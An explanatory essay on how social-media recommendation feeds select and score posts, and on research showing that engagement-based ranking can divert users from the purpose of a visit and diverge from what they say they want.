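# How recommendation systems alter users' goals and autonomy without their awareness

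## Recommendation feeds, user goals and autonomy: the basic ideas

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Video sites, music services, news apps and online shops all use them. On most social media platforms the main page is a feed, a continuing stream of posts and advertisements that shows more with every swipe, as Graff notes in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025). Nobody could look through everything on offer, so some selection is unavoidable. People disagree about whether this selection draws users away from what they came to do, whether it changes what they like, and whether they can tell.

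Suppose Maya opens an app to tell a friend when her train arrives. The first screen shows a recommended video of a man restoring a rusty axe. She watches it and some of the videos that follow, then closes the app twenty minutes later without sending the message. It isn't obvious whether she forgot the message or decided it could wait, or whether she is developing a lasting taste for restoration videos. To answer these questions, it helps to know first how the app chose the video.

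### Four stages from upload to screen

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the usual four-stage design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

First, automated moderation filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. This stage typically removes the same items for everyone. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest a particular user. It has to be fast, so it relies on methods that need little computation, such as collecting recent posts from accounts the user follows or running a small model that approximates the bigger one in the next stage. On YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

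In the ranking stage, a larger model examines each candidate, and the system gives it a score meant to reflect the value of showing it to this user at this moment, then sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, because scoring items one at a time can fill the top of a feed with near-copies, such as ten posts about the same political scandal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason for variety: a less varied feed may be more engaging in the short term but still make the platform worse for the user over a longer period.

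Maya's axe video had gone through all these steps by the time her first screen appeared. It passed the filters. It came from an account she does not follow, but it entered the candidate set because it resembled things she had watched before, and it scored well. Perhaps another axe video scored nearly as well, and re-ranking moved the second one further down the feed, where she saw it five minutes later.

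Real systems are less tidy than this. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that the social network X published in 2025. That code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and filters them both before and after ranking. The newer system that X (2026) describes in its documentation checks for spam, violence and gore after it has picked the top posts. Some companies want to eliminate separate stages. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has built OneRec, a single model that replaces separate retrieval and ranking steps at about a tenth of the running cost, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). *TGR* (2026), a paper on the systems of the Chinese company Tencent, sets out a similar aim, although the ranking model it describes still scores each item separately. In a system like OneRec, retrieval and ranking are better understood as tasks than as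 separate components.

### How the score works

In most feeds the number that decides the order is mainly a weighted sum. Models trained on records of past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share an item, and how long the user will look at it. Platforms call such recorded behaviour engagement. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces an illustrative version from Thorburn and colleagues, whose engagement part is:

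Score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

Pr is a probability between 0 and 1, and viewing time is measured in minutes. In this example, either the axe video or a friend's holiday photo could appear at the top of Maya's screen. The predictions below are invented.

| | Weight | Axe video | Friend's photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
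| Probability of a comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected viewing time (minutes) | 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | **6.46** | **2.10** |

The video scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 6.00 = 6.46, and the photo scores 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 2.10. Maya is six times as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to comment on it, but the video ranks higher because she will probably look at it for longer. If the platform cuts the weight on viewing time from 4 to 0.5, the video scores 1.21 and the photo 1.40, so the photo ranks higher even though nothing about Maya has changed. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the predictions, which are forecasts of what users will do, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of how much each action is worth.

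The full formula also has terms that lower an item's score. The illustrative version subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait. If a classifier put that probability at one half for the axe video, the video's score would drop by 5 to 1.46, and the photo would come first. Thorburn and colleagues conclude that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". In the online publication Lawfare, a group that includes members of Instagram's policy staff makes the same point and adds that feeds use people's answers to surveys. Their point is a fair correction to cruder accounts of these systems, though some of the writers have an obvious interest in making it.

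Platforms rarely publish their actual weights, and X is the main exception. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. That formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao report that the weights X published in August 2026 reduced the weight of a reply to 5. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists other weights from the same disclosure: about 20 for copying a post's link to share it, about 4 for following the author, about 1 for a repost and still 0.5 for a like.

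These figures are easy to misread because each weight multiplies a probability. A 20% chance of a like adds 0.1 to a post's score, and so does a 0.5% chance that the user copies the link. Outsiders also cannot reliably recompute a real feed from published code. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that X had left out.

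X's current documentation lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, all of them reactions to a post or its author. They include liking, replying to and lingering on a post, as well as blocking an author or reporting a post, which count against the post. None of them measures whether the user finished what she opened the app to do, and the simplified formula has no term for this either. Maya's errand therefore played no direct part in the score that put the axe in front of her. This is one of several reasons why a ranking system that relies on behaviour can be wrong about what people want.

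### What Maya wanted

A visit intention is what a person means to do on a particular visit to an app. Maya's was to tell her friend the arrival time. A standing goal lasts beyond one visit, and one of Maya's is to be asleep by midnight. A feed can interfere with either one without affecting the other. If Maya opens the app at six in the evening and watches axe restoration videos for twenty minutes instead of sending the message, she fails to do what she came for, but her bedtime is unaffected. If she sends the message at half past eleven and then watches videos until one, she does what she came for but misses her bedtime by an hour.

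Preferences are harder to define because people use the word for at least three things. A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. Suppose the app showed Maya a survey, and she ticked the box for fewer videos and more posts from friends. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from what she does. Someone who saw only the log of her twenty minutes would probably infer that she likes restoration videos and wants more of them.

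That inference can be wrong. Brown gives six reasons a user might stop at a video for twelve seconds, all of which would look the same in the log. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may only have been eye-catching, or the user may have hated it and watched anyway. The user may not have been watching at all, and may have stopped scrolling because a spouse started to talk.

A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering her goals and values. It is close to what Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, calls a second-order desire, a desire that the person endorses on reflection. After thinking it over, Maya might conclude that she is glad to watch a man restore an axe on a Sunday afternoon but does not want to see him when she has a message to send. This preference matches neither the box she ticked nor her viewing log. Survey answers can be hasty,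 or chosen because they sound respectable, so they do not always show what people want on reflection.

Some evidence suggests that people's feeds can conflict with what they say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes humility and hedonism. They then compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the "For You" feed that X's ranking system assembles. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts in line with them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what angers them, which the system counts as interest. However, the study measured users' general values, not what content they wanted to see. Someone who values kindness may still want to read about cruelty,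 so the mismatch suggests but does not prove that a feed fails to show what its user wants.

### Three separate claims

Maya's unsent message could easily suggest that the app has changed her without her knowing. That idea combines three separate claims, which need different evidence.

- **The feed diverted the visit.** Maya departed from her visit intention, which is called intention drift, and the feed helped to cause the departure. To establish this, a researcher has to know what she meant to do when she opened the app, and have some idea of what she would have done with a different first screen.
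- **A preference changed.** What Maya likes or wants is now different and stays different. This is a preference shift. Twenty minutes of viewing cannot establish it. A researcher would have to compare her tastes before and after, preferably somewhere other than the feed itself, since a feed that offers more axes will produce more axe-watching whether or not she has come to like them.
- **Maya did not notice.** Here someone has to ask her, and has to be clear about what she is supposed to have missed. It could be the passing minutes, the forgotten message, the software's part in choosing the video, or a slow change in her own taste.

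Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose Maya remembers the message after three minutes, thinks she ought to send it, and keeps watching. A month later she cares no more about axes than before. The feed diverted her visit, but it didn't change her tastes, and she knew at the time what was happening.

Now suppose Maya opens the app every evening for three months to watch videos for half an hour, and does exactly that each time. She had no interest in old tools when she started, but she ends up owning several and cheerfully tells her friends that the app got her into it. The feed never diverted her, but her preference has changed, and she knows that the app changed it. Graff has a related example. Alice logs in to a fictional social network, scrolls past photos of friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, and buys concert tickets after following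 an advertisement. Graff doesn't give Alice a task that the feed could have diverted her from. The worry is where her wish to go out came from, although Graff doesn't say whether that wish outlasts the concert.

Lack of awareness can also occur alone. Maya might believe that the first screen shows the newest posts in order, unaware that software chose them for her. She might then send her message at once and leave, without the software's choice affecting what she did or wanted.

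None of the three claims settles whether something has gone wrong. If the first screen had carried a notice that Maya's line was closed, a diverted visit might have been the best thing that happened to her that evening. Much of the moral worry about feeds concerns autonomy, which means governing one's conduct by one's own aims and reasons. A person can be busy and even content without autonomy if something else determines what she does. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. Graff's proposal, one of several, is that people must be able to respond to good reasons and that their reasons must fit their wider commitments. The log of Maya's visit would be the same whether she looked at the axe, judged that her friend could wait and decided that she had earned a rest, or would have put the video away at once if she had remembered her friend standing on the platform.

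## How ranking systems learn from impulses instead of stated goals

Even if the company behind Maya's app had no interest in advertising money and only wanted its users to be glad they came, she might still end up with a feed she would not have chosen. The company would find twenty minutes of restoration videos in the log of her visit, conclude that she enjoyed them, and show her more. If she watched those too, the company would take this as confirmation.

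Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the mistake in general terms. A recommendation system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences. An inversion problem is a task whose goal depends on a mental state that the data do not contain, so the state has to be inferred from behaviour. Their example is a smart pantry that orders food according to what its owner eats. It reliably restocks milk, but the owner can't resist Doritos, and has so far coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those, and the owner eats far more Doritos than she wants to. The manufacturer doesn't profit from this, since it wants owners to like the pantry enough to tell their friends about it.

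More data of the same kind would not help. A longer record of the owner's eating would better predict how many Doritos she will eat, but it would not reveal whether she wishes the pantry would stop buying them. The paper compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can't use echo times until someone converts them into distances using the physics of sound in water. To interpret clicks, a platform would need a similar theory of how people's wants turn into actions.

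A post's position, like impulse, can separate what users engage with from what they want. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices and did not judge the lower posts to be worse or less relevant. Some of the engagement a platform records therefore reflects where it placed the post. Search engines have improved their results by correcting for this effect, which *The Inversion Problem* cites as proof that even a rough correction is useful. Impulse is harder to correct for, because a platform knows where it placed a post but not the user's state of mind.

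### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to maximise its users' welfare but can see only how long each visit lasts. In the model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, although philosophers disagree about whether they should count as such.

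The user goes through items one at a time, and four quantities determine how the visit goes.

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. Once she has had enough, further items on that visit are worth nothing to her.
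- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user takes the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

A visit then has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. She takes one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Each brings her a net gain of *v* − *W*. The impulsive self makes no difference yet, because the reflective self wants to continue anyway.

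In the second part she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. She takes at least one unwanted item with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs her *W*, since she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Putting the two parts together gives:

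Expected visit length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility is negative, the user does not visit. Her reflective self makes that decision, and the model assumes that she correctly predicts how well visits turn out on average.

Now let *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, so that an item she wants is worth half as much again as the alternative.

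| | *q* | *p* | Visit length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

With the very moreish feed, the user takes five items she wants and gains 2.5, then takes another 2.5 items she doesn't want and loses the whole gain. With the feed that stays interesting for longer, she wants all 7.5 items. The platform sees the same visit length in both cases. If it tested either feed against the original, it would find visits were 50% longer and would probably adopt the change.

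If a platform kept raising *p*, visits would lengthen until *p* passed about 0.714, and then the user would suddenly stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that whenever only *p* changes, the value that produces the longest visits leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They connect this with people who go "cold turkey" and delete an account they had been using heavily.

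### When longer visits are a good sign

Moreish content is not always bad, since the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.8*p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit from 5 items to 6 and increases utility from 2.5 to 3.5. Raising *p* further, to about 0.86, lengthens the visit to nearly 11 items but reduces utility to zero. A platform that looked only at visit length would not see where to stop, because visits keep getting longer after utility starts to fall.

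Visit length can also mislead when impulse plays no part. For example, an app might offer a long series of lessons to someone who could have learned to fix a tap from one short video. If *p* stays at 0 while *v* falls to 1.2 and *q* rises to 0.9, the visit doubles from 5 items to 10 but utility drops from 2.5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the feed with the longest visits can be worse for the user than another available feed only if it is more moreish or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

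They also prove that maximising visit length serves users almost as well as possible if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. They compare this to a party host who sees an empty salad bowl and can safely refill it. An empty bowl of potato chips is harder to interpret, because some guests may hope the host takes it away.

A platform can't learn from visit lengths alone whether people stay because they value its content or because they are acting on impulse. It could ask people after each visit how satisfied they were. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer if *p* is greater than *q*, and eventually rises if *q* is greater than *p*. The platform could also count how many people visit at all, since a moreish feed may lengthen some people's visits while driving others away. It could also suggest a break partway through a visit.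 Users who still want to be there will carry on, but those continuing only on impulse get a chance to leave, so many departures would suggest that *p* is high. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so a platform could also learn something from which videos gain the most viewing when it is switched on.

The model leaves out habit and assumes that users correctly predict how good their visits will be on average. This second assumption may make the results too optimistic, because a user who underestimated *p* could keep returning for visits that leave her worse off, which the model rules out.

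### Enrichment and temptation

The two-selves model explains how long people stay, but not which item they pick. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model that choice. Their account suits YouTube or Netflix better than a scrolling feed, where users take in most posts almost as soon as they appear. Each item has some enrichment, which is the value the user gets from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

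Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment at the moment of choosing. Her options always include something outside the platform, such as another app or going to bed. The figures below are invented, with λ set to 0.25 for Maya.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary about bridges | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
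| Axe video | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Gossip on another app | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Sleep | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

A well-meaning platform might recommend the documentary because it is more enriching than the axe video. But if Maya's alternative is gossip on another app, she will choose the gossip and get an enrichment of 1, whereas the axe video would have kept her on the platform and given her 4. If her alternative is sleep, the documentary is the better recommendation because she will ignore it and go to bed. Adding the axe video would keep her up. An extra option can therefore leave her worse off, whereas in most models of recommendation it can't, because the user can ignore it.

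One author kept a DVD of "Lawrence of Arabia", a film nearly four hours long, for four months and returned it unwatched. The author later watched the film on a fifteen-hour flight, with little else to do, and learned from this about outside options, the other things a person could do instead.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform should recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment, accounting for the chance that the user turns it down for something else. This requires the platform to know how enriching people's lives are when they aren't using it, which the researchers suggest measuring with short surveys. Their recommender did better than the alternatives in a simulation with 1,000 artificial users and in a test based on real film ratings from the website MovieLens, although they had to simulate the clicks in the second test. These results show that the method works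 if people behave as the model assumes, but not that people actually behave that way.

### Fast choices and slow choices

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that ranking systems favour quick reactions even if nobody intends them to. Quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, which makes them easier to predict, so a system optimised for accurate predictions will rely on them. If this is right, rankings should differ most from what people want in situations where people act fastest.

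Agan, Davenport and colleagues had already tested a version of that prediction in *Automating Automaticity*, a working paper dated January 2023. They studied people's tendency to favour their own group, because psychologists had found that snap decisions are usually more prejudiced than slow ones.

In a laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose names signalled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock, and were told this was plenty of time. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant. The researchers then trained a recommendation algorithm on each set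 of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by members of the participant's own group 2.7 positions above the others, compared with about 1 position for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly higher without time pressure (0.8 points against 0.5). Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices still showed a larger gap (3.3 positions) than the one trained on unhurried choices (1.9). Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many choices, which can bring out a tendency too faint to detect in the raw data. That is plausible, but only the first experiment provides evidence that time pressure makes people themselves more biased.

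The researchers then compared two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. In a survey of 300 users, people reported more deliberation about friend suggestions on all nine measures. For the main audit, 662 US users shared their screens over Zoom while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average.

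The team found no such gap in People You May Know, where data from 436 users rule out a difference of more than about 0.19 places. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a News Feed gap of 1.11 places. They again detected no gap in People You May Know, although this smaller sample could not rule out one of up to about 0.84 places.

These results fit the theory, but the researchers acknowledge that the two parts of Facebook differ in more than speed. They also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. The News Feed gap is also fairly small, at just over one place out of sixty.

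The interviewers also recorded the recent reactions of 104 users. Among these users, friends from the user's own group accounted for 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to. Facebook's ranking therefore fell between what users said they wanted and what they reacted to, as one would expect if it had partly learned from their reactions.

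### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared a ranking with stated preferences more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

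Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that engagement ranking mostly shows people things they don't want. Still, Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform, but users reported getting only a little more of what they wanted.

For political tweets, however, participants liked the ranked ones less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. This may be partly because the ranked political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

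Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. It removed attacks on the reader's own side but kept about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's feed had.

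In the Facebook audit, by contrast, people's stated preferences showed less favouritism than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately and not just by reflex. They also point out that the pool held only twenty tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents for people to choose.

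Both audits asked users to rate individual posts, and those ratings can miss an ongoing goal. A user might sincerely want to see every football tweet in her timeline and also want to be asleep by midnight.

Later studies have found similar gaps, although it is still unclear how common they are. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. Each person then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. However, the researchers analysed only 20 people and excluded the four who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*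 (2025), participants chose values by which to rank their feeds, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of their engagement-based feeds.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined the logs of a mobile news app from January to June 2026 and found a closer match between users' stated interests and their clicks. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. The figure was still 62% when Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, because many people share the same popular interests. Stated interests provided some information about readers but left out much of what they went on to read.

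The older figures may not describe today's feeds. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings from TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date, and X has changed its ranking system since Milli and her colleagues collected tweets for their study.

### Can anyone trust stated preferences?

A sceptic could accept all these results and draw the opposite conclusion. Perhaps people ask for science and fact-checking because they like to think of themselves as serious, and click on gossip because they enjoy it. They may also be bad at predicting what they will want. On this view, clicks are better evidence than stated preferences because they show what people do when they have an actual choice. The gaps between what people say and what they do would then reflect their flattering ideas about themselves rather than a fault in the feed.

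Participants' wish to see themselves favorably is a real problem for these studies. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce it in follow-up interviews by asking participants to design a feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. But people may be even more high-minded when choosing for someone else. Agan and colleagues handled the problem better, because their participants did not know that the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. To hide a bias, a participant would have had to keep track of her ratings for each group across as many as sixty posts. The researchers also argue that if vanity were distorting people's answers, it should have affected friend suggestions too. This argument is less convincing, because people have little reason to flatter themselves when saying how familiar someone is.

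Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings are imperfect too. In their model, temptation influences how people rate an item, but less than it influences what they choose. If Maya gives enrichment a weight of 0.75 when she rates things, she rates the documentary 6.5 and the axe video 4.5. Unlike her choices, her ratings put the two in the right order, but her rating of the axe video is still slightly higher than its enrichment of 4.

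People may struggle to predict what they will want partly because they are asked poor questions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that people often leave out important details when they describe the feed they want. After an interview that asked them to refine their wishes and consider awkward cases, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline and 29% preferred the baseline.

A more general reply to the sceptic is that stated preferences can be useful even if they are inaccurate, as long as they go wrong in different ways from behaviour. In the two-selves model, data on visit length cannot distinguish the very moreish feed from the one that stays interesting for longer, because both produce visits of 7.5 items. Even a crude survey could tell them apart. If all users exaggerated their satisfaction by the same amount, the survey would still rank the feeds correctly. It could rank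 them wrongly if users exaggerated more about one feed, for example because it was full of science lectures that they felt they ought to enjoy.

Platforms could guard against learning from impulses by combining several kinds of evidence. Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to identify the kinds of content where people's clicks differ from their stated wishes, then adjusting the ranking of that content for everyone. Platforms could also compare quick actions with slower ones. In a survey of 576 adults, people reported thinking much more carefully before some online actions than before others. If a certain kind of post gets many clicks but few considered comments, its clicks may be a poor guide to what people want. Slower actions can also be impulsive, so giving them more weight would reduce the problem but not remove it.

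*The Inversion Problem* concedes that nobody can measure a person's true preferences, but argues that an imperfect estimate is still useful. It advises that the smart pantry keep supplying all the fruit and vegetables the owner wants, but allow for the possibility that the Doritos may keep running out for more than one reason.

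## How a feed diverts a visit from its purpose

Maya saw the axe video before sending her message because the app opened on it. If she had seen it afterward, it would hardly have interfered with her errand. Because the order of events matters in diverted visits, this section follows one visit from the opening screen to the moment when the user might have left.

### The opening screen

Many apps show recommendations before the user does anything. For *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and interviewed 16 of them afterwards. One had opened an app to look up something important, but short videos filled the first screen. "I'm not here for this, but I ended up getting caught in it," the participant said.

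The person in that story might have been sidetracked whatever the opening screen showed, so an experiment on web browsers provides better evidence of whether an opening screen makes a difference. In *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018) gave eighty volunteers an extension that replaced Firefox's new tab page. Every five days for two months, the researchers switched between four versions of the page without telling the volunteers. The versions showed icons for the volunteer's most visited sites, icons for their least visited sites, Firefox's normal mix of frequent and recent sites, or nothing.

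People visited 15% more distinct sites on average when the new tab page was blank than when it showed the normal icons. None of the eighty volunteers visited more sites with the icons. The icons affected even people who didn't click on them. When the new tab page was blank, volunteers typed the addresses of rarely visited sites from it more often. They typed them only slightly more often from pages that were already open, where no icons would have appeared anyway. About 80% of the change appeared in the first session after a switch, which is too soon for a gradual change in taste to explain it. But among 42 volunteers who continued for longer, the effect also grew over seven weeks.

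The screen showed icons drawn from each person's own history, not a feed, and nobody recorded what the volunteers meant to do. The change also involved only about half a percent of all page visits. It could still produce a 15% rise in the number of different sites visited because each site counts once, however often it is visited. But because the researchers controlled the display, the study shows that an opening screen can influence where people go next, even when they ignore the icons.

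### A video next to the search box

Maya's message would take ten seconds to write but has almost no immediate appeal, whereas the axe video has plenty and is already playing. The video would compete with it in the same way if it appeared a few seconds later, on her way to the message.

In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied where in an app people get sidetracked. For a week, software recorded which parts of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the Korean messenger KakaoTalk 29 Android users aged 19 to 27 were using. After a session, it asked which of those parts they regretted using. People tended to get sidetracked where recommended posts sat close to a tool they used on purpose. On Instagram, for instance, suggested posts appear beside the search function, so someone looking up a friend's account also sees them. Participants also described going through an app's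 features out of habit, which had little to do with why they had opened it.

YouTube users often say that recommendations make them feel less in control of their time on the app. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 US users of the mobile app, asking each to name three things about it that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time and three that made them feel least in control. Of the 720 answers, 467 named a specific design feature. Recommendations came up most often, in 27% of those answers, and mostly as something that reduced control.

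| Feature | Answers | Share saying "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (all) | 128 | 77% |
| Irrelevant recommendations | 42 | 100% |
| Relevant recommendations | 45 | 53% |
| Settings for recommendations | 41 | 81% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

People disliked irrelevant recommendations because they had to scroll past them to find what they wanted. Better predictions would help with that, but not with relevant recommendations, which can divert a visit even when people enjoy the videos. People were almost evenly divided about these. Some were pleased that YouTube recommended videos to their taste. Others liked the videos but felt there were too many or that they came at the wrong time, like the person who kept watching church videos at night.

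One respondent used YouTube's "Not interested" button to hide videos that were tempting but not educational. The app had no option for videos that users found interesting but didn't want to watch at that moment.

These counts show which features come to mind when people think about control, but not how often each one diverts a visit. Everyone had to give three complaints, even if they had fewer. People may also be too quick to blame the app. Lukoff and colleagues set aside answers that named no feature. Of these, 28 credited the user's own willpower for being in control, while only one blamed a lack of willpower for losing it, a difference the researchers suspect reflects a self-serving bias.

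In design sessions for the same project, thirteen other YouTube users said they wanted more control when they had a specific aim, such as cooking a recipe, but were happy to leave the choices to the app when they only wanted to relax. Whether a user welcomes the same recommendations can therefore depend on why they opened the app.

### After the first video

When a video ends and the viewer has to start the next one herself, she has a natural moment to remember what she came for or decide that she has seen enough. Autoplay removes that moment by starting another video unless she stops it.

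Automatic playback cannot be the whole problem, though. YouTube's playlists also play one video after another, yet in 39 answers about playlists, no respondent said that they reduced control. Respondents chose the videos on a playlist in advance and described its end as a "good place to stop". Autoplay picks the next video for them, and a list of recommendations has no end. One person said that a good related video leads to "just one more", which "becomes a couple hours". Cho and colleagues found the same pattern with short recommended videos, which led people to watch "just a bit more" until they had stayed much longer than they wanted.

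An audit of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, found that recommendations tended to move away from the subject of the first video rather than deeper into it. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) programmed browsers to open a video and then scroll through the next 50 recommendations. They started from 2,124 videos about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, 281 about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and 2,137 on general subjects. They repeated the process with the browser watching each video for 3 seconds, for 15 seconds, or in full up to a minute, and collected 685,842 videos in all.

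A language model then rated how relevant each recommended video was to the political topic the browser had started from. Relevance fell to nearly zero at the first recommendation, however long the browser had watched, and most of the videos were soon entertainment. Someone who opened a Short to learn about the Taiwanese election would probably have learned little more about it by swiping.

The browsers were logged out and had no viewing history, so these results describe what a new visitor would see. A feed that had Maya's history might well follow one axe video with another. The audit also tested relevance only for the two political topics. It measured how far the videos moved from a subject, which doesn't show whether a viewer strayed from her purpose. Somebody who wanted five minutes of amusement could see fifty unrelated videos and still be doing what she came to do.

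### How often messaging turns into browsing

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) recorded the intentions and behaviour of 17 Android users in the United States over one week in the summer of 2024. During some periods of phone use, selected by the study's software, the question "why are you here" appeared whenever a participant opened an app and stayed for more than five seconds. The options included communicating with others, getting information, browsing social media and having no specific goal. Once the participant answered, the software took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, participants reviewed their screenshots and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they regretted each session.

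The researchers recorded 3,946 app sessions of all kinds. For closer analysis, they kept 664 sessions on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit, which together produced 34,313 screenshots. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort the screenshots into categories such as private messaging, searching, reading comments and viewing recommended content. In a test sample from these apps, its labels matched those of human coders on about 79% of screenshots. The researchers excluded X because its recommended feed and its feed of followed accounts often look the same in a screenshot.

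Instagram users tended to begin with messages and posts from accounts they followed, and recommended content took up more of the screen after about a minute. TikTok users saw mostly recommended content from the start.

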